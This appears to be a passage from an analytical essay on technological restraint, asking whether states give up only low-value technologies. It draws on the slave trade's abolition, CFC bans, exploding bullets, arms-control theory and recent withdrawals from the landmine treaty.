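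*Does Decline Make Sense?* (Ryden 2001) makes the best recent case for Williams. It argues that both sides misread the price of sugar because they used London prices. Those prices rose during the wars with France, partly because merchant ships needed more guns and sailors and had to wait for convoys, and partly because of general inflation. Ryden instead used Jamaican plantation accounts, which managers had to swear to before a magistrate if the owner was abroad. Some of these accounts record what merchants paid for sugar on the island, before freight. Adjusted for inflation, that price fell by more than 40 percent between 1795 and 1807.

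This is good evidence that planters were in difficulty, but it doesn't show that the trade had lost its value. Prices in 1795 were unusually high because a slave revolt had wrecked production in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. Planters were also selling more. If the price falls by 40 percent and output rises by 50 percent, revenue falls by only 10 percent, and British consumers get more sugar for less money. Ryden grants that Britain's trade with the islands was at its peak in 1807.

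The slump probably mattered more for the vote in Parliament. Between December 1806 and February 1807, many members with ties to the Caribbean switched to supporting abolition. The colonies Britain had recently conquered enjoyed the same tariff privileges as the old ones, but they had plenty of uncultivated land and needed many more slaves to work it. A ban on imports would therefore hurt planters there more than established planters, who already had a workforce. The members who switched were trying to keep sugar profitable, much as whaling companies cut their catch in the 1930s to protect their profits.

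Most historians now side with Drescher on the main point. Burnard (2020), in *Slavery and Industrialization*, judges that the claim of decline has held up worst of all Williams's arguments, though he allows for a short period of difficulty around 1805–07. Davis complains that neither Drescher nor his supporters have explained why so many people at the time thought the islands were failing, and suggests that old, small colonies such as Barbados may have shaped this impression. The economic explanation still has defenders. Eltis (2024), in *Abolition*, counts them as one of the main groups in the scholarship of the past two decades, alongside historians who emphasise slave rebellions and others who emphasise changing attitudes to violence. When History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026) asked lecturers about the act of 1833, one pointed to economic factors and another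 to the resistance of the enslaved.

### What Britain gave up

Britain gave up less than the whole value of the plantations in 1807, because planters kept the slaves they had. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and about 5,000 lives, through its campaign against the slave trade. (The items they list add up to 1.95 percent. The difference equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with lost sales to slave traders.) The 1.78 percent includes costs Parliament did not vote for in 1807, such as compensation for slave owners after 1833.

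Losing the slave trade, including the goods that merchants supplied to it, accounts for a loss of 0.55 percent of national income a year. Reduced exports to the West Indies account for another 0.54 percent, though some of that loss came from emancipation. The total loss from ending the trade was therefore probably between half a percent and one percent a year. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

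Members of Parliament may have expected to lose less. They were voting during a war in which the British navy dominated the Atlantic, so rivals could not easily take over the business that British traders left. They also expected other countries to follow Britain soon. Most did not, and slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. Parliament underestimated C, the term in the decision rule for the loss if others carry on.

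Parliament acted mainly in response to a moral campaign, though an odd one by modern standards. In 1791–92 abolitionists presented 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. Many of the campaigners were Protestants outside the Church of England, and Kaufmann and Pape argue that they were willing to pay for abolition less from sympathy with Africans than from fear that God would punish England. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen explained the calamities of war as such a punishment. Anyone who believed this would count the punishment as H, harm to the state itself, and would have found no commercial argument strong enough to outweigh it.

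Conservatives had a political reason to agree to abolition, since it let them show that an unelected elite could respond to public opinion and was easier to concede than wider voting rights. Planters and slave merchants also had less power in Parliament than one might expect from their wealth. They had perhaps 20 to 36 firm supporters in the House of Commons, compared with about 30 committed abolitionists.

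Petitions against the British slave trade peaked in 1792, fifteen years before the act that abolished it, so they cannot explain why abolition came in 1807. The Commons passed a bill in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it. A more sympathetic government in 1806, the war and the sugar glut all help to explain the timing. But campaigners had already made abolition popular, and the trade was still worth a great deal to the country as a whole when the act passed.

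### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, do not burn and are not very poisonous. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere, which blocks ultraviolet light. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption at the 1986 level and then required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the century.

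The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when manufacturers could already use butane, propane or a simple pump, often for less money. Spray cans therefore roughly fit the common account of the Montreal Protocol, which is that the treaty was possible because DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had developed alternatives by 1986.

For most other uses, the replacements were not ready. HFC-134a looked suitable for refrigerators and car air conditioners and did not harm ozone, but nobody produced it commercially, and toxicologists had not finished testing it. Another replacement, HCFC-22, was already on sale for air conditioning in buildings, but it did not suit all equipment and also did some damage to ozone.

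DuPont studied alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said that replacements could reach the market in about five years if customers had a reason to buy them, and it endorsed international limits on CFCs, though not yet a complete ban. In early March 1988, almost six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, its chairman told three American senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

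When diplomats agreed the treaty, the main producer was offering them a forecast that depended on regulation. Other companies moved quickly to replace CFCs once they knew that supplies would shrink. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, presented a solvent made from plant compounds that could clean circuit boards. Electronics manufacturers then found that many boards needed no cleaning if they were soldered differently. CFC producers pooled their toxicity tests, and the first commercial plants for HFC-134a opened around 1990. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

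It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. Engineers also knew about the ozone hole over Antarctica, which scientists had reported in 1985, and American companies expected national rules with or without a treaty. But both were reasons to expect restrictions, and without restrictions a refrigerator maker had little to gain from a coolant that cost more and required new compressors. Regulation, or the expectation of it, seems to have created most of the market for CFC replacements outside spray cans.

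The forgone benefit was modest for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost about $21 billion in 1985 dollars, spread over many decades, which is about half a percent of the country's 1985 output. An estimate that low depends on the assumption that engineers would find replacements. The agency valued the benefits of the restrictions at more than a trillion dollars even if the United States acted alone, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer.

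The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this calculation decisive. In an essay excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, he argues that complying with the Montreal Protocol would have benefited the United States even if no other country had complied, so cheating by others was no reason to stay out. A similar calculation for greenhouse gases gave the opposite result, and the United States aggressively opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that followed ten years later. Sunstein adds that Britain at first dismissed ozone depletion as greatly exaggerated but later called for strong limits on greenhouse gases, which makes it hard to attribute either country's position to a general concern for the planet.

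The ozone case is evidence against the claim that governments wait until a substitute is on sale before restricting a technology. It does not show that they will accept a large loss, because American officials expected to lose little and to prevent enormous harm to their own citizens.

### Exploding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 designers had a version that also exploded in soft targets, including people, and caused terrible wounds. The Russian government offered to give up such bullets if other states did the same and invited them to a conference in St Petersburg. Nineteen states accepted the resulting declaration of 1868, which bans explosive or inflammable projectiles that weigh less than 400 grams, but only in wars between states that accept it.

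The scholar Vagts judged that explosive bullets were "certainly not devoid of all military utility". They let a rifleman destroy a wagon from a distance that would otherwise have required artillery. But armies kept their artillery, since explosive shells weighed more than 400 grams and so fell outside the ban. An ordinary bullet also already put a soldier out of action. The military value given up was therefore small, though probably above zero, and no one has a figure for it. Like the blinding lasers of 1995, the bullets were not obsolete, since they had just improved.

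The declaration argues that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough to do this, and that weapons which make their deaths inevitable go too far. This moral argument depends on the weapon adding little military value. Paul Scharre notes that weapons which cause unnecessary suffering are by definition those whose harm to soldiers exceeds their military value. An army gains little from using them and can expect retaliation, so restraint tends to sustain itself. Such bans can hardly refute the claim that states give up only what is worth little, because low military value is one of the criteria for banning a weapon this way.

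Fear of rivals also played a part. Russia made its offer conditional on what others did and may have wanted to stop the bullets from spreading to every European army. Americans later had the same interest in discouraging germ weapons and lasers. When Prussia proposed that the conference discuss other military inventions, Britain, which led in industry, objected.

Britain's response to a ban on a similar weapon suggests that a major power would have resisted a ban on exploding bullets if it had valued them more. In 1899 most states at the first Hague peace conference agreed to ban bullets that expand in the body. British forces used such bullets in colonial wars, and their commanders believed that ordinary ones did not reliably stop a charging man. Britain refused to join the ban until 1907.

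Small explosive projectiles later became useful against aircraft, which nobody had considered in 1868, because a single hit could bring down a plane. Air forces adopted them despite the 400-gram limit, and draft rules for air warfare that jurists wrote in 1923 expressly allowed them. Governments continued to treat bullets designed to explode inside a person as illegal, so the ban survived only where they still gave up little by obeying it.

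### Waiting for a substitute or creating one

The CFC industry had candidate replacements for about a decade but did not sell them. A replacement that costs more than the original has few customers while the original is legal, so firms have little reason to finish developing it. A government that waits for the original to lose its value before restricting it may therefore wait indefinitely, since the original is valuable partly because it is unrestricted.

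Suppose that a ban prompts engineers to develop a better substitute, which takes them T years. The best alternative is worth S₀ a year until then and S₁ afterwards. Over N years, users lose

L = T(V − S₀) + (N − T)(V − S₁)

In an invented example, a technology is worth 100 a year (V), today's best substitute is worth 40 (S₀), and a better substitute that takes five years to arrive is worth 95 (S₁). If the government bans the technology at once, users lose 60 a year for five years and 5 a year for the next twenty-five, or 425 in all. If the government announces the ban five years ahead, users can keep the original until the better substitute is ready, and they lose only 125, or about 4 a year over the thirty years. An official who looked only at the substitutes on sale today would have put the loss at 60 a year and might have rejected the ban.

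The harm continues during the notice period, and giving notice works only if companies believe the deadline. DuPont's research in the 1970s stalled when the threat of regulation receded. The treaty's staged cuts were effective partly because governments had set dates for them and gave no sign of backing down.

A restriction adopted after a substitute became available can look the same in hindsight as one that prompted the substitute's development. In both cases a new product replaces the old one, and a historian who sees the restriction and the replacement a few years apart may assume that the substitute came first. Sperm-oil replacements are a disputed case. The useful evidence is when customers could buy the replacement and why its makers said they invested in it. A patent or a laboratory sample is not enough, because a substitute that nobody manufactures does little to reduce what users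 give up.

Regulation can also lead to a substitute with its own problems. HFC-134a does not deplete the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut back on it and other HFCs.

Sometimes no adequate substitute appears, as happened when Britain banned the slave trade. Abolitionists had expected that planters who could no longer buy captives would improve their treatment of the slaves they already had, and that births would then make up for the lost imports. The slave population grew in the United States, but in the British colonies it fell between 1807 and 1834, by 10.8 percent in Jamaica and 25.3 percent in the newer sugar colonies, according to Davis's review in The New York Review of Books. After emancipation, few free people would accept plantation work on the old terms. Planters brought in hundreds of thousands of indentured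 workers from India, but the colonies never recovered their earlier advantage over Cuba and Brazil. Britain still kept the ban and spent decades pressing other countries to adopt it.

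## How well does low value predict restraint across many cases?

In a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, M. W. Royse concluded that governments restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". He based this on what governments had decided at The Hague around the turn of the century. They had kept high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes as legitimate weapons, but had condemned expanding and exploding bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and free balloons, which he thought useless.

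Crootof (2015) quotes this passage in a law review article and finds that later practice partly supports it. Taken literally, the rule means that halving a weapon's effectiveness doubles the chance of a restriction, but nobody has measured either quantity well enough to check. A looser version, that governments restrict less effective weapons more often than more effective ones, is easier to test. Royse considered only how well a weapon works, which is V in the decision rule. The forgone benefit also depends on the substitute, so a state might give up a very effective weapon if it had another that did the same job.

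### What matters besides usefulness

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed the legal history of about a dozen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, to find traits that separated the weapons states agreed to restrict from those they refused to. Watts lists six traits and thinks effectiveness may be the most important.

In Watts's account, a weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies that other weapons can't, or because it can decide a war. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries can reach soldiers inside bunkers. Despite long campaigns against these weapons, states have restricted their use mainly where civilians are concentrated. Nuclear weapons can decide a war, and the states that own them have refused any specific ban on their use.

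Watts's other traits are the weapon's novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it threatens the existing military and social order, and how notorious it is. For example, states readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect because surgeons struggle to find them. Novelty predicts little, since states accepted early limits on gas and germ weapons but resisted them for submarines and nuclear weapons. Wide deployment usually protects a weapon from restriction, yet many states eventually banned landmines and cluster munitions that their armies already had.

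Crootof started from the bans that other writers cite most often, whether or not they worked. They cover nine kinds of weapon or warfare: crossbows, aerial bombardment, submarines, nuclear weapons, cluster munitions, landmines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Crootof counted a ban as successful if states enacted it and used the weapon less as a result. Two of Crootof's eight factors concern value. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, and if armies have another way to achieve the same thing. Unlike Royse, Crootof therefore treats V and S separately.

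The remaining factors are needless suffering, indiscriminate effects, a clear and narrow ban, earlier regulation of similar weapons, public campaigning, and support from enough of the states that matter. Crootof doesn't rank the eight factors, but plays down needless suffering and indiscriminate effects. Campaigners claim that almost every weapon they oppose causes needless suffering, so the claim does little to improve a ban's chances. Nearly everyone accepts that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate, but the states that own them have not agreed to a ban.

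In the widest survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth collected attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poison to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. They counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even partly or for a time. In their scheme, states want a restriction when a weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. Horribleness includes cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of setting off a war or an arms race. Whether the restriction works depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether others can tell if they do, and how many countries have to join.

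Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a restriction, but not the only one. They argue that if usefulness were all that mattered, far more states would use gas, if only to make enemy troops fight in masks. They also describe a German bayonet of the First World War with a saw along its back for cutting wood. The saw was useful, but Germany withdrew the bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

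A much larger body of evidence also supports fear of retaliation as an explanation for restraint. In the later version of their study, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's research on violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same, and Morrow concluded that unilateral restraint is rare. His research concerns how states keep agreements during a war, and they may have different reasons for making them.

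The three studies judge usefulness from how weapons had performed in war and from what governments and other scholars had written about them, rather than measuring it on a scale.

### Crossbows, submarines and bombers

Failed bans are as informative as successful ones, because a trait that both groups share cannot explain why some bans succeed and others fail. Crootof finds that most failed bans were on extremely effective weapons.

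A church council banned the crossbow in the twelfth century. It gave humane and religious reasons, but Watts thinks the real purpose was to protect mounted nobles from a weapon that could kill them in their armour. Soldiers kept using the crossbow. This is a slightly unfair test of Royse's rule, since the churchmen were trying to restrain other people, much as the countries without whalers did in 1982.

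Britain had the strongest surface fleet and the most to fear from submarines, but several attempts to ban them in the twentieth century failed. The older law of the sea required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew on board before sinking their ship. Germany tried to follow this rule early in the First World War and found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, so obeying the law meant giving up most of what made the submarine useful.

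The history of aerial bombing fits Royse's rule best because governments changed their minds as the technology improved. In 1899 they banned dropping explosives from balloons, which were too inaccurate to be much use. They limited the ban to five years because they expected better airships soon. France, Germany, Japan and Russia had all been parties to the first ban but did not ratify the 1907 renewal. Another 1907 rule prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns, but its drafters had not foreseen how hard it would be to defend any town against aircraft.

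Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failures partly to the kind of rule. The limits on submarines and bombing allowed some uses and prohibited others, and such rules tend to collapse in wartime. Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. A complete ban on bombers might have held better, because a crew could not have broken it by accident.

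This explanation is hard to separate from Royse's. States that value a weapon will usually refuse a complete ban and accept, at most, a rule about how to use it. The most useful weapons therefore tend to have the weakest rules, and a small set of cases can't show whether restrictions failed because the rules were weak or because the weapons were useful.

### Inspection as the obstacle

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a different explanation for why states keep their most important weapons. Rivals would usually both be better off if they agreed to arm less and saved the money. Inspectors could in principle detect cheating, but inspections strict enough to reassure one side may also show it how to attack the other.

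Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability τ. Let G be the amount the agreement saves the two sides, which the watching state can offer as a reward for keeping it. Let W be what the first state can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapon, and L what it gets if the other catches and punishes it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state will not cheat if

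[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ λ(W − L) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, since the watching state also finds out if the arming succeeds.

In an invented example, G = 20, λ = 0.1, k = 2, and the new weapon would improve the cheater's position by W − L = 100. The temptation is then 8, and the agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If the weapon adds only 50, the temptation is 3, and a chance of about 6 percent is enough. Now suppose that any inspections able to detect more than 20 percent of attempts would also reveal enough to make the watching state prefer attacking to keeping the agreement. The two states can then agree to limit the weaker weapon but not the stronger one. A fall in the weapon's value makes agreement easier, as Royse would expect, but a better spy satellite would also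 make it easier.

If inspection carried no such danger, states in the model could always reach an agreement, however useful the weapon. This result contradicts sceptics of arms control such as the think tank NIPP, which in an August 2026 paper ridiculed the idea that hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

Coe and Vaynman tested their explanation on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They chose these settings for their variety. The arms races in them account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Many of the disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces or belonged to the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown.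 In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Cases involving low-value weapons don't help distinguish the two explanations, because Coe and Vaynman also expect agreement when there is little reason to cheat. Valuable weapons that were easy to monitor provide a better test. Battleships were among the most important weapons of the 1920s, and the great powers limited them by treaty without any inspections, because nobody could hide one under construction. They could not agree on aircraft or armies, which a country could expand quickly using civilian factories and conscripts. A proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them in SALT I after satellites had improved, even though the missiles had not lost their value. However, these treaties only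 capped numbers on both sides, so each country gave up less than it would have under a ban.

In 1987 the superpowers went further and agreed to eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Talks had failed in the early 1980s, when the United States proposed inspections at any place and time. They succeeded after American officials designed a sensor for one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles. This is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, but both countries still had other nuclear missiles, and Soviet politics had changed too. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of a later book by Vaynman, describes how a change of leader or social unrest can itself make rivals more willing to agree.

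Submarines and city bombing are better evidence for Royse. The rules on them mostly limited how states used the weapons in war, and sunk ships and burning cities can be seen without inspections. Fear of inspection cannot explain why those rules failed, though it may explain why states could not limit the number of bombers. A weapon's usefulness seems to matter most for rules about its use, and the difficulty of inspection seems to matter more for rules about possession.

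Neither explanation gives campaigners much of a role. *How not to stop the killer robots*, by Rosert and Sauer, cites research finding that humanitarian campaigns changed governments' preferences and won agreements even against the interests of militarily advanced powers. If so, a technology's value is partly an obstacle for campaigners, and their strategy affects how often they overcome it.

### Larger collections

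The next step would be to count many more cases. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technological restraint, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons apply to advanced AI. Many of the cases need much more analysis.

The list is useful for finding cases, but what each case shows depends on how we read it. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Weak batteries would also explain the decline, which would make it an ordinary case of an inferior product losing to a better one. Other entries have little to do with either value or danger. For example, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

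AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, lists only three investigated cases. AI Impacts finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature. It estimates the value passed up at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering and $1 billion to $10 billion a year for nuclear power. For trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines, it estimates $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. If these estimates are roughly right, the cases are counterexamples to the claim that people only give up what is worthless. But because the collection includes only valuable-looking technologies that people resisted, it cannot show how often people resist such technologies.

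*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Uppsala University, covers the largest set of agreements analysed. It sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how states check compliance. In the strictest group, an independent body verifies it. In the others, states report on themselves, only consult each other, or do nothing. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

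Wan and colleagues did this work at a two-day research event, and some of their classifications look doubtful. They mention SALT as part of the era of independent inspection, though the superpowers used their own satellites to check each other's compliance. They also treat the lack of oversight as a weakness, which it sometimes is, but the battleship treaties had no inspections because they didn't need any. States might leave out oversight because the weapon is worthless, because cheating is easy to see, or because inspection would be too dangerous, and the 40 percent figure probably includes all three kinds of case.

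None of these collections records how much each technology was worth to the decision-makers just before they decided, or how good their best alternative was. AI Impacts comes closest, with estimates of value for three cases. The collections also have no matching sample of unrestrained technologies, and the Uppsala data include no failed negotiations. More cases therefore don't yet provide a better test of Royse's rule.

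### Why the pattern is hard to measure

The studies judge usefulness in hindsight, and they don't always agree. Watts writes that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof writes that they have proved useful in many situations, and treats the success of the ban on them as an exception to Royse's rule. Crootof suggests that landmines may be another exception, but also cites a scholar who thinks the ban on them succeeded partly because they were losing their military value. The claim should be tested against the value that governments expected at the time, because anyone who already knows that a ban worked may be tempted to decide that the weapon wasn't very useful. When governments banned gas shells in 1899, nobody knew how effective they would be, and in 1915 Germany still hoped gas would win the war.

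There are also too few cases to separate the causes. Eight factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 256 ways, but Crootof covers only nine kinds of weapon. Those nine are not independent, since old prohibitions on poison helped bring about the bans on gas and germ weapons, and the landmine ban helped lead to the one on cluster munitions. The studies also share most of their cases, and Scharre and Lamberth built on the other two, so the three studies' agreement about usefulness is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

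Looking only at banned weapons can make low value seem to predict restraint even when it doesn't. Suppose states banned 10 of 100 low-value weapons and 2 of 20 high-value ones. They banned a tenth of each group, so low value made no difference, but because 10 of the 12 bans cover low-value weapons, a list of bans would seem to support Royse strongly. To calculate the real rates, we would also need to count the weapons nobody tried to ban, which is hard because most useless weapons disappear without a treaty. Some valuable weapons are also easy to miss. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage, and few people now think of it as a weapon that the United States gave up.

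A restriction can also make a technology look useless by ending its development. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes how American regulators tightened the rules on nuclear power until new plants were no longer profitable. No plant that utilities began after 1978 was finished until 2023, and countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. The rules are part of the reason nuclear power is a poor technology in the United States, but someone who looked only at the cost of a new plant today might conclude that the country gave it up because it was poor. Bans can have the same effect on weapons, since an army that may not use a weapon has little reason to improve it or train with it. Bans can also change how people describe a weapon. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to say that biological weapons are illegal because they are indiscriminate,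 rather than because a treaty bans them.

Submarines and aircraft were crude when governments first discussed limiting them, and they became formidable over decades in which nobody stopped their development. Comparing today's aircraft with weapons that states banned a century ago makes the banned weapons look much worse, even if the two were about equally useful at the time. A fair comparison would have to use evidence from before each decision and include the weapons that states considered banning but kept.

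## Do late bans last if the technology becomes valuable again?

When a government bans a technology it no longer values, very little changes at first. The ban could matter later, if the technology becomes useful again and the government has to decide whether to go back to it. Anti-personnel mines are the best test so far. In 2025 and 2026, five European countries left the treaty banning these mines because they wanted the option of using them.

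### What a ban could add

A country that has destroyed its stocks and closed its factories needs time and money to start again. A ban may also stigmatize the weapon, which can embarrass even governments that never signed. The firms and military units that depended on the weapon turn to other work, so fewer people have a reason to lobby for its return. If the ban is a treaty, other governments can also accuse a state that violates it of breaking its word.

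All of this makes a return more expensive. If E is the total extra cost, a state that has accepted a restriction goes back to the technology only when

B + C > H + P + E

With C = 10 and H + P = 20, as in the first example of the decision rule, the state accepts a restriction if B is below 10. If leaving the restriction has no downside, the state returns to the technology as soon as B rises above 10. If the downside is E = 30, the state keeps the restriction until B passes 40. In this model, a ban can survive a moderate recovery in the technology's value, but not a large one.

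A ban may also keep a technology's value low. In *Regulating new tools of warfare*, Standfield argues that negotiating humanitarian limits can lower a weapon's perceived strategic value, and notes that most countries now reject mines and cluster bombs, which armies once considered indispensable. Standfield wrote this in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The case against mines in the 1990s

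In 1996 the ICRC, which was campaigning for a ban, published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940. The study found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. A minefield was of little use unless soldiers watched it and covered it with fire, and mines often injured the troops who had laid them. The same year, fifteen retired American commanders told President Clinton in an open letter that giving up mines would be militarily responsible.

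But a weapon can be worth having even if it never decides a war. A minefield that delays an attack by a few hours may be valuable to a small army waiting for reinforcements. An army that expects to fight abroad, where mines mostly get in its own way, loses much less by giving them up. The United States refused to join the treaty because it thought it still needed mines in Korea, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

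In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which forbids members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. By 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million mines.

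The treaty also seems to have influenced countries that never joined. Abramson reports that the United States stopped producing mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also refused to export them until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. Stigma probably contributed to this restraint, but the United States also had little use for mines in the wars it was fighting.

### Five countries leave

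The five countries that left had all joined after the treaty came into force in 1999, two of them more than a decade after:

| | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian Latvian Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, they cited the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus and said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They also wanted to signal that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. Estonia's minister said at the time that his country had no plans to acquire the mines, so Estonia may have cared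 more about sending that signal than about having the mines.

Finland had a more specific military case. The Finnish Defence Forces concluded that mines would slow an attacker and reduce Finnish casualties, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. Mines are also simple to use, which suits an army of conscripts. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said Finland left the treaty partly because of what Ukrainians had told it about the effects of mines, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026).

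The mines had hardly changed, but Finland had become more likely to need them. It plans to buy the same two kinds it had before, one that soldiers bury or lay on the ground and one that they fix above it, for example to a tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that minefields would be worth 200 to a country during an invasion. If the chance of invasion rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, their expected value rises from 2 to 20. A weapon can therefore regain its value without any technical progress if a neighbour becomes more dangerous.

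These governments also probably never thought mines were worthless. Finland joined the treaty only in 2012, years after most of Europe. The claim that mines had little military use was most persuasive to countries that did not expect an invasion. In December 2025, some delegations at the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva still rejected any claim that mines were militarily useful.

### What the mine ban changed

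The treaty did little to stop the five from leaving, since members only had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons. Nobody imposed a penalty, though at the Geneva meeting the remaining members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

A withdrawal cannot take effect while a country is at war, so Ukraine, which was fighting off an invasion, said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that researchers for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines found that Ukraine had been using mines. They also found new use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, none of which has joined the treaty.

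The practical obstacles lasted longer than the political ones. Finland had destroyed its mines after joining the treaty. Mikkonen says they can last more than 50 years in storage, so without the treaty Finland might still have had a usable stock. In July 2025 officials told Reuters that Finland and Lithuania looked set to begin production the following year. By October 2026 Finland was still finding out which companies were interested. It wanted a million mines, had set aside about €100 million for them, and hoped production would start in 2028. It also had few foreign suppliers to choose from, because most of its partners still belonged to the treaty and could not make mines.

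The ban also left Finland without an established mine industry, but the Defence Forces still made the case for mines, since banning one weapon doesn't abolish a country's general staff. Half a dozen companies were then able to make them. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to manufacture millions of mines.

The United States, which has not joined the treaty, has also loosened its limits on mines. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive that dropped geographic limits on American forces' use of mines. It lets commanders decide when to use mines that deactivate themselves after a time, a type the treaty also bans.

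The treaty has survived, with 162 members in late 2026. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined as the others were leaving. Most members face no likely invasion, so their membership is weak evidence of whether the ban can last if mines become valuable again. Norway is better evidence because it stayed despite bordering Russia. Its foreign minister told Reuters in 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines again. Norway had also hosted the conference where states agreed the treaty's text, so it had more of its reputation at stake. But its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is 1,340 kilometres long, so Norway probably had less to gain from mines than Finland.

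### Cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left another treaty, the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians later. The states that agreed to the ban did not include the United States, Russia or China. Russia and Ukraine both used cluster munitions after Russia's 2022 invasion, and in 2023 the United States began supplying them to the Ukrainian army. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the convention in July 2024. The government gave notice that September, citing the Russian threat, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw.

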